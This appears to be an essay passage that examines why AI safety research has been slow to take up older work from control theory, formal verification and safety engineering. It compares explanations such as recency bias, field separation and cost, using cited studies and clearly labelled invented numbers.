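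Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) attributes the earlier lack of use to the years of expert effort that verification required. Anthropic sells the model that reduced this effort, but people with other interests agree. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* says that even experts find this kind of proof slow and error-prone. category.xyz's *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a proof that took four person-weeks by hand in July 2025, and estimates that AI could now do more than 95% of it.

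Other projects soon followed. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof covering everything one complete program does on the type of processor found in most servers. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, November 2026) says that AI has made verification mainstream, but warns that verified systems can still have bugs.

The effort that verification requires explains this pattern much better than forgetting does. The strongest evidence is that its advocates in AI safety identified this obstacle in advance. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro described seL4 as the product of "gargantuan effort" and argued that AI would have to do such work quickly and at scale before verification could help. They knew the method well and were waiting for it to take less work. The British research agency ARIA also funds a programme on AI-enabled formal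 methods, and its *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis v2* divides the money between theory and practical applications.

The test is imperfect, though. AI also made verification more necessary, because it writes a great deal of code that someone has to check and helps attackers find bugs. An announcement by a famous company also made an old subject seem new and popular, so people who follow fashion would have taken it up at the same time as people who had been waiting for it to become less expensive. And much of the early work came from verification companies, which had never forgotten the methods, so it is weak evidence about researchers who had never learned them.

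Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists practical barriers besides cost, including missing tools and users' reluctance to switch to verified code. Some old programming languages may also lack a precise mathematical definition, without which nobody can prove anything about programs written in them.

Denning's labels are a better candidate for a forgotten result, because tracking them takes much less work than proving a kernel correct. Prompt injection got its name in 2022, and the two systems based on her idea appeared in 2025. In between, many developers trained models to ignore injected instructions or used classifiers to detect them, and attackers kept getting through. Someone who knew the 1976 paper could have proposed labels at the start. But agents that could send money or email were still rare in 2022, and the labels only became practical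 with a new design that used two models, so at least part of the delay had other causes.

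## Other explanations and how to tell them apart

Several causes could explain why Denning's labels were slow to reach AI safety research, and the same is true of most other gaps between AI safety research and the older fields. An old theorem may not fit systems that learn, or it may take too much work to apply. Researchers in different fields have different training and read different journals. They may get more credit for a new idea than for reusing an old one, or they may already use the old idea without saying where it came from. These explanations predict different patterns of citation and use, but the patterns overlap enough that some obvious tests cannot tell the explanations apart.

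### What each explanation predicts

Recency bias, popularity bias and separation between fields would each produce a different pattern of citations to papers on control theory and verification. If AI safety researchers prefer recent work, they will cite new papers from these fields but not old ones, and they will pass over old machine learning papers too. If they prefer popular work, they will cite the famous papers and miss equally useful ones that few people know. If the fields are separate, they will cite neither new papers nor old ones, because they attend different conferences and use different search terms. The likely exceptions are works as famous as the Kalman filter.

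If researchers avoid a method because it fails on neural networks, rather than because of bias, we should expect them to describe it in surveys but leave it out of their systems. If they avoid it because it takes too many resources, we should expect them to start using it soon after it takes fewer.

If researchers get more credit for new formulations, existing ideas will keep reappearing under new names, whether they date from last year or the 1960s. If the field has absorbed an old idea, researchers will use it in their papers without citing the source.

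| Explanation | Do they cite new papers from the older fields? | Famous old works? | Useful but obscure old works? | What else should happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recency bias | Yes | No | No | Old machine-learning papers do just as badly |
| Popularity bias | Only well-known ones | Yes | No | Hiding citation counts changes what people read |
| Field separation | No | Rarely | No | Citations appear when someone moves between the fields |
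| Poor fit | In surveys | In surveys | Rarely | Tests of the method show little gain, and nobody uses it |
| Cost | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rarely | Use grows when the method gets cheaper |
| Rewards for new formulations | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Old ideas return under new names |
| Absorption | Yes | No | No prediction | Papers use the famous ideas without a source |

Nearly every explanation in the table predicts that AI safety papers will rarely cite obscure old control theory, so a low citation rate is almost no help in identifying the cause. Whether they cite new control theory is a much better test. Suppose experts choose 100 papers from each of four groups, all about equally useful for certain AI safety problems, and count how many of them this year's AI safety papers cite. The numbers below are invented.

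| Group of 100 papers | Recency bias alone | Separation alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| New machine learning | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Old machine learning | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| New control theory | 80 | 8 | 8 |
| Old control theory | 20 | 8 | 2 |

Recency bias divides the count by four in both fields, and separation between the fields divides it by ten for both old and new papers. The critics usually point to the last row, which is low in every column, but only the two middle rows differ across columns. The growth of the field would not distort this count much, because growth mainly reduces old papers' share of references, which this test does not measure. The hard part is getting experts to agree on which papers are equally useful, and no one has tried this in a citation study of AI safety.

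Popularity bias and separation are harder to tell apart, because a paper that is famous among engineers may have few citations within AI safety. Poor fit is also hard to distinguish from the effort a method requires. Verifying a large network can take exponential time, for example, which could count as either. A drop in the effort required would help settle the question, but the proofs that became easier to produce in 2026 received too much publicity to be a clean test.

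Some reasons for not citing older work leave no trace in the published paper. A researcher who tries an old method, finds it useless and doesn't report the attempt will publish the same reference list as one who has never heard of the method. Similarly, if a paper uses an old idea without citing a source, readers can't tell from that whether its author absorbed the idea from earlier work or rediscovered it.

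An experiment could avoid some of these problems. It would give AI safety researchers a problem and a list of abstracts, including several from control theory, and randomly vary the date and citation count that each person sees. Half the participants would see the control abstracts rewritten in the vocabulary of machine learning. If a later date makes people more likely to open a paper, they prefer recent work. If the rewriting makes them more likely to open the control papers, vocabulary was the barrier. If people open the papers, understand them and still reject them, the likely reason is that the methods don't suit the problem or take too many resources to use.

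### Evidence that the fields are separate

Most of the evidence on separation is testimony, which can show that people have a certain experience but not how common it is. The fullest account is the journalist Celia Ford's December 2025 article in Transformer, *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Researchers who worry about catastrophic risks from AI have built their own training programmes, funders and online forums, partly because universities were slow and for years regarded the subject as fringe. Many live near one another in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, and some share houses.

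Ford reports that researchers in natural language processing complain about newcomers to interpretability, who they say don't engage with the main academic conferences and journals and therefore tend to "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods. Ford doesn't list the methods or count the cases, and the people complaining may feel that newcomers have taken credit for their work. But if the complaint is right, recency bias explains it poorly, because language research is itself young and fast-moving, and the newcomers would be missing fairly recent work by people who study the same models.

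In 2023 David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, listed the reasons that AI safety researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing at machine-learning conferences. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write such papers, and were too busy. Researchers who never submit to a conference can still read its papers, but they miss out on its reviewers, and a reviewer from another field is one of the few people likely to point out that their idea is 40 years old.

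The article also offers some evidence of attention bias. Adam Gleave, founder of the research organisation FAR.AI, told Ford that by the time a machine-learning conference starts, people have usually seen its big papers on Twitter. Anyone who finds papers that way will see mostly new and popular ones.

The best testimony for telling the explanations apart comes from *Talk* (2020), a short introduction to a lecture on near-term AI safety. In it, Aryeh Englander wrote that AI safety researchers often knew the related work in computer science and machine learning well, but that many did not know about a larger and longer-established community that tests and assures autonomous systems. Separation between the two communities would have hidden this work from them, but a preference for new papers would not have, because the work was still in progress at the time.

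Some safety engineers, in turn, know little about AI. In a 2024 message titled *Stuart Russell on AI Safety ... "I don't know"*, a member of a mailing list for system-safety engineers wrote that, of the colleagues they knew who were helping to write AI standards, only one or two had any experience with AI technology before they started. The writer compared this to explaining how to build compilers without knowing how to parse a formal language. Recency bias among AI safety researchers cannot explain this lack of experience among safety engineers.

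Larger studies have measured a different gap, between AI safety and AI ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers, about half from each field, and had a language model score how far each paper engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' ideas. They classed 95.4% as disengaged. This figure may overstate the separation, because a paper gets the lowest score for engagement if it never mentions the other field, and many papers on narrow technical problems have no reason to. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also warn that when groups share conferences but work separately, one may rediscover the other's concepts without citing them, but they did not measure how often this happens.

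### Do alignment researchers build on one another's work?

Alignment researchers have argued online about whether they build even on one another's work. One of them claimed that talented newcomers nearly always pursue a new direction, so doubling the number of researchers does little to speed up any one line of work. On this view, newcomers do this because nobody knows which approach to alignment will succeed, and because people can make progress only by following their own intuitions.

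Another participant blamed forum culture, writing that people there prefer to reinvent an idea and formalise it in their own way because it is more fun and earns more votes from readers. Journals, by contrast, usually make an author connect a new version of an idea to the earlier ones.

Others replied that it makes sense to spread out early on, and one backed this with a calculation. Suppose each approach takes 30 years on average to succeed, with the same chance of success every year. If ten people pursue ten independent approaches, the first success will come after three years on average. But if every approach takes exactly 30 years, ten approaches are no faster than one. The harm from not building on each other's work therefore depends on how much luck affects the time to success, which nobody knows.

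All of this is opinion, and none of it is about control theory, but it suggests that the neglect of old theorems may be part of a wider habit. If researchers also overlook recent work by colleagues they know personally, neither the theorems' age nor the distance between the fields fully explains the neglect, and rewards for new formulations become more plausible as a cause.

Researchers can also be rewarded for reusing old ideas. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel published a paper pointing out that a popular training method was integral control, and Nguyen and colleagues published a similar one about activation steering. The new part of both papers was the connection to an old idea.

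### The critique from critical-systems engineers

The most detailed criticism comes from engineers who work on systems that can kill people if they fail, such as aircraft controls. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, summarise how their field approaches safety in eight steps:

1. Describe the environment in which the system will operate.
2. State what effects the system should have on that environment.
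3. Look for hazards, meaning circumstances that could lead to harm.
4. Write safety requirements that limit what the system may do and how often it may fail.
5. Check that these requirements deal with all the hazards.
6. Specify how the system will work.
7. Build it, and verify that it meets the specification and the safety requirements.
8. Put the argument and evidence together in an assurance case, which outsiders can challenge.

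Bloomfield and Rushby examined company and national frameworks for AI safety and found no discussion of this kind of engineering. The frameworks relied on weaker checks such as red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. The one exception they found was *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which they judged to cover only the first, fourth and seventh steps. It left out the search for hazards, the check on the requirements and the assurance case, which they consider the hardest and most important parts.

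Their account of aviation counts against the view that formal verification is AI safety's great omission. They report that no modern aircraft has crashed because of a failure in the seventh step, although engineers there rely mainly on code reviews, automated analysis of the code and testing, "with very little formal verification". The accidents came from missing or mistaken requirements. Before the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, nobody had properly dealt with the possibility that a single faulty sensor could push the aircraft's nose down. Aircraft engineers have known about formal verification for decades and mostly do without it, so its rarity in AI safety needs no special explanation such as attention bias. Cost could explain it, or the fact that other methods have been good enough.

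AI safety researchers have borrowed one method from safety engineering, the safety case. British nuclear regulation formally introduced it in 1965, and since 2024 it has spread quickly through AI safety research and into the policies of leading AI companies. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reviewed the resulting papers and found that every one surveyed drew on safety engineering in some way. The foundational papers cited reviews and guidance from 2007 to 2016, and later documents such as the Singapore Consensus took their definition of a safety case from those papers. A method from the 1960s therefore reached AI safety through intermediate sources, which is hard to reconcile with a simple bias against anything old.

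Feakins and colleagues complain that AI safety cases have lost much of the original method. In aviation, engineers develop a safety case alongside the aircraft from the first design until its retirement, and the aircraft is safe because of the choices they made, not because it didn't crash in tests. The AI versions mostly argue that a finished model is safe to release. One of them cites evidence for a claim about cyberattacks but leaves out the argument that should connect the two. An influential paper recommends adding "risk cases", an idea that the British Ministry of Defence had already reviewed and rejected.

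No row in the table predicts this pattern, in which researchers cite and use a method but get it partly wrong. Separation comes closest, because people can pick up a method's name and general idea from a few papers but usually learn its details and failed variants from colleagues. The changes may also have been deliberate, since a developer that has already trained a model can no longer redesign it from the start.

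Feakins and colleagues think Ryan Greenblatt, a critic of AI safety cases, was repeating an old argument, perhaps without knowing it. Greenblatt argued that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence, and that writing safety cases could harm their thinking. Safety engineers have long had the same worry about "paper safety", where people merely use a document to approve what they had already decided.

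*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) takes up the third of Bloomfield and Rushby's steps. STPA, a method developed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, is derived from control theory. Analysts treat a system as a set of feedback loops and look for ways each could go wrong. According to Mylius, AI developers' frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic way of finding hazards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites Mylius's paper. If developers still do not use STPA, poor fit could explain why the method is cited in a survey but not used. So could cost, or the normal delay after a paper published the previous year.

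Other AI safety researchers cite Leveson too. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) lists her 2011 book *Engineering a Safer World* along with industrial safety standards, and an essay from a 2026 AI safety conference, also called *Engineering a Safer World*, applies her ideas to the loss of control over AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini noted in 2025 that the idea of AI safety as a branch of safety engineering was becoming popular. The barrier between the fields is evidently incomplete. Popularity bias would lead researchers to cite the same well-known author repeatedly, but her book is also readable, free to download and about exactly this kind of problem.

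Independent verification, a more basic practice, may have transferred less well. Safety engineers expect people other than the developers to verify a critical system. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports a pilot study that found no independent verification in ten papers on AI alignment and safety. With so few papers, the true share with independent verification could be as high as about 26%, even if the sample were random. One person also classified all the papers, and the study had no comparison group, so it cannot show that AI safety is worse than the rest of computer science.

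### Three replies to the critics

One systems-safety engineer who also works on AI risk describes talking to several AI organisations and finding them seriously sceptical that these methods apply to AI. This is one person's account, and the engineer does not name the organisations. If it is accurate, the organisations knew about the methods and judged that they would not fit, so the remaining question is whether they were right.

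The critics concede part of this. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that their process is difficult to apply to general-purpose models. The developer doesn't know where people will use the model, so nobody can complete the first five steps in the usual way, and nobody understands a trained network well enough to complete the next two. Feakins and colleagues expect difficulty in applying formal methods to such models, and add that engineers have long doubted the methods' practicality even for ordinary software. Because these critics have good reason to promote the older methods, their concessions are better evidence of poor fit than the same statements from an AI company would be.

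But the concessions apply more to the model than to the system around it. A company that gives an AI agent access to its payments knows the environment, so it can list the hazards and put a guard between the agent and the bank. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend working through representative applications for this reason. The missing-state objection to control theory also applies more to the model than to the surrounding system.

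Another reply is that speed matters more than complete scholarship. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, told Ford that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, a delay he compared to three years in other fields. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that someone who expects human-level AI to take off within two years may feel there is no time to write. Perrier describes a related view among practitioners, who would rather learn by experiment than wait for a formal analysis that they lack the resources to do well.

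This is a good argument against waiting for journals, but a weaker one against reading them. If one literature search in 20 turns up a result that saves three months of work, or about 65 working days, the average search saves a little over three days and is worth doing if it takes less time than that. A researcher could reasonably skip it for a quick experiment on a model that will soon be out of date. She should look much harder when working on a safeguard that companies will rely on for years, because a mistake there would do far more harm than losing three months of work. Language models have also made searching faster, although they tend to suggest popular papers.

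The critics may also stand to gain from their conclusions. Bloomfield and Rushby call themselves outsiders, neither AI researchers nor developers, but they were among the first to propose structured safety cases, and their paper recommends Assurance 2.0, their own version of the method. Feakins, Habli and Morgan belong to a British centre that trains researchers in safe AI systems. People who have spent their careers on a method tend to see uses for it everywhere, and companies that adopt it will need people who know it. This does not make the critics wrong, and Transformer has an interest on the other side, since its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also pays for much of the AI safety research that the article criticises.

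Anyone can also check the critics' specific claims by reading a company's framework to see whether it describes a systematic search for hazards. It is much harder to establish whether such a search would have made the company's model safer, and none of these critics ran a comparison to test that. Gehrmann's comparison of reward models with older metrics is still the better example of how to support a charge of neglect.

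### Is separation itself an attention bias?

Separation between fields need not involve a bias, because a researcher who never comes across a paper on barrier functions has not chosen other work over it. In a broad sense, though, separation is always about attention, since people in one field do not look at work in another.

The case is less clear when people choose to stay separate. They may say they already work with everyone they want to talk to, or hire only people they know because that is easier than vetting strangers. These preferences may be stronger than usefulness warrants, which would make them biases. But they favour familiar people rather than recent or popular papers, so they are not recency or popularity bias.

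The distinction matters because the two causes call for different remedies. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 researchers have problems that an old theorem might help with. Only 5% come across it, half of those skip it because it is old and little cited, and it helps one in five of those who read it.

| What changes | Come across the theorem | Read it | Use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 25 | 5 |
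| The bias disappears | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| The separation disappears | 1,000 | 500 | 100 |
| Both disappear | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 |

With these numbers, removing the bias alone would add five users, while ending the separation alone would add 95. Once the separation is gone, removing the bias would add another 100 users instead of five. The bias would matter more if most researchers already came across the theorem and skipped it. If the separation ended with the bias still in place, 400 of the 500 people who read the theorem would get nothing from it, and all 500 would waste their time if it fitted nobody's problem.

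Search engines could reduce a bias towards new and popular work by hiding dates and citation counts, and reviewers could help by no longer rewarding recent references. Neither change would help a researcher whose search never returns the paper. She needs a colleague who trained as a control engineer, or someone to restate the theorem in terms she knows, as Menner and Lavretsky began to do by translating Nagumo's paper. If cost is the obstacle, funding should go into better tools, but if the method doesn't fit the problem, it should go into new theory or a different approach.

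Connections between separate research fields tend to depend on a few people. In the networks that Roytburg and Miller studied, 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between AI safety and AI ethics, and removing the best-connected authors separated the two groups further. Control theory also seems to have reached language models through a few researchers, such as Xiao and Tabuada, who already knew it. An organisation that wants more of the older work could probably get it faster by hiring someone like them than by asking its staff to read older papers.
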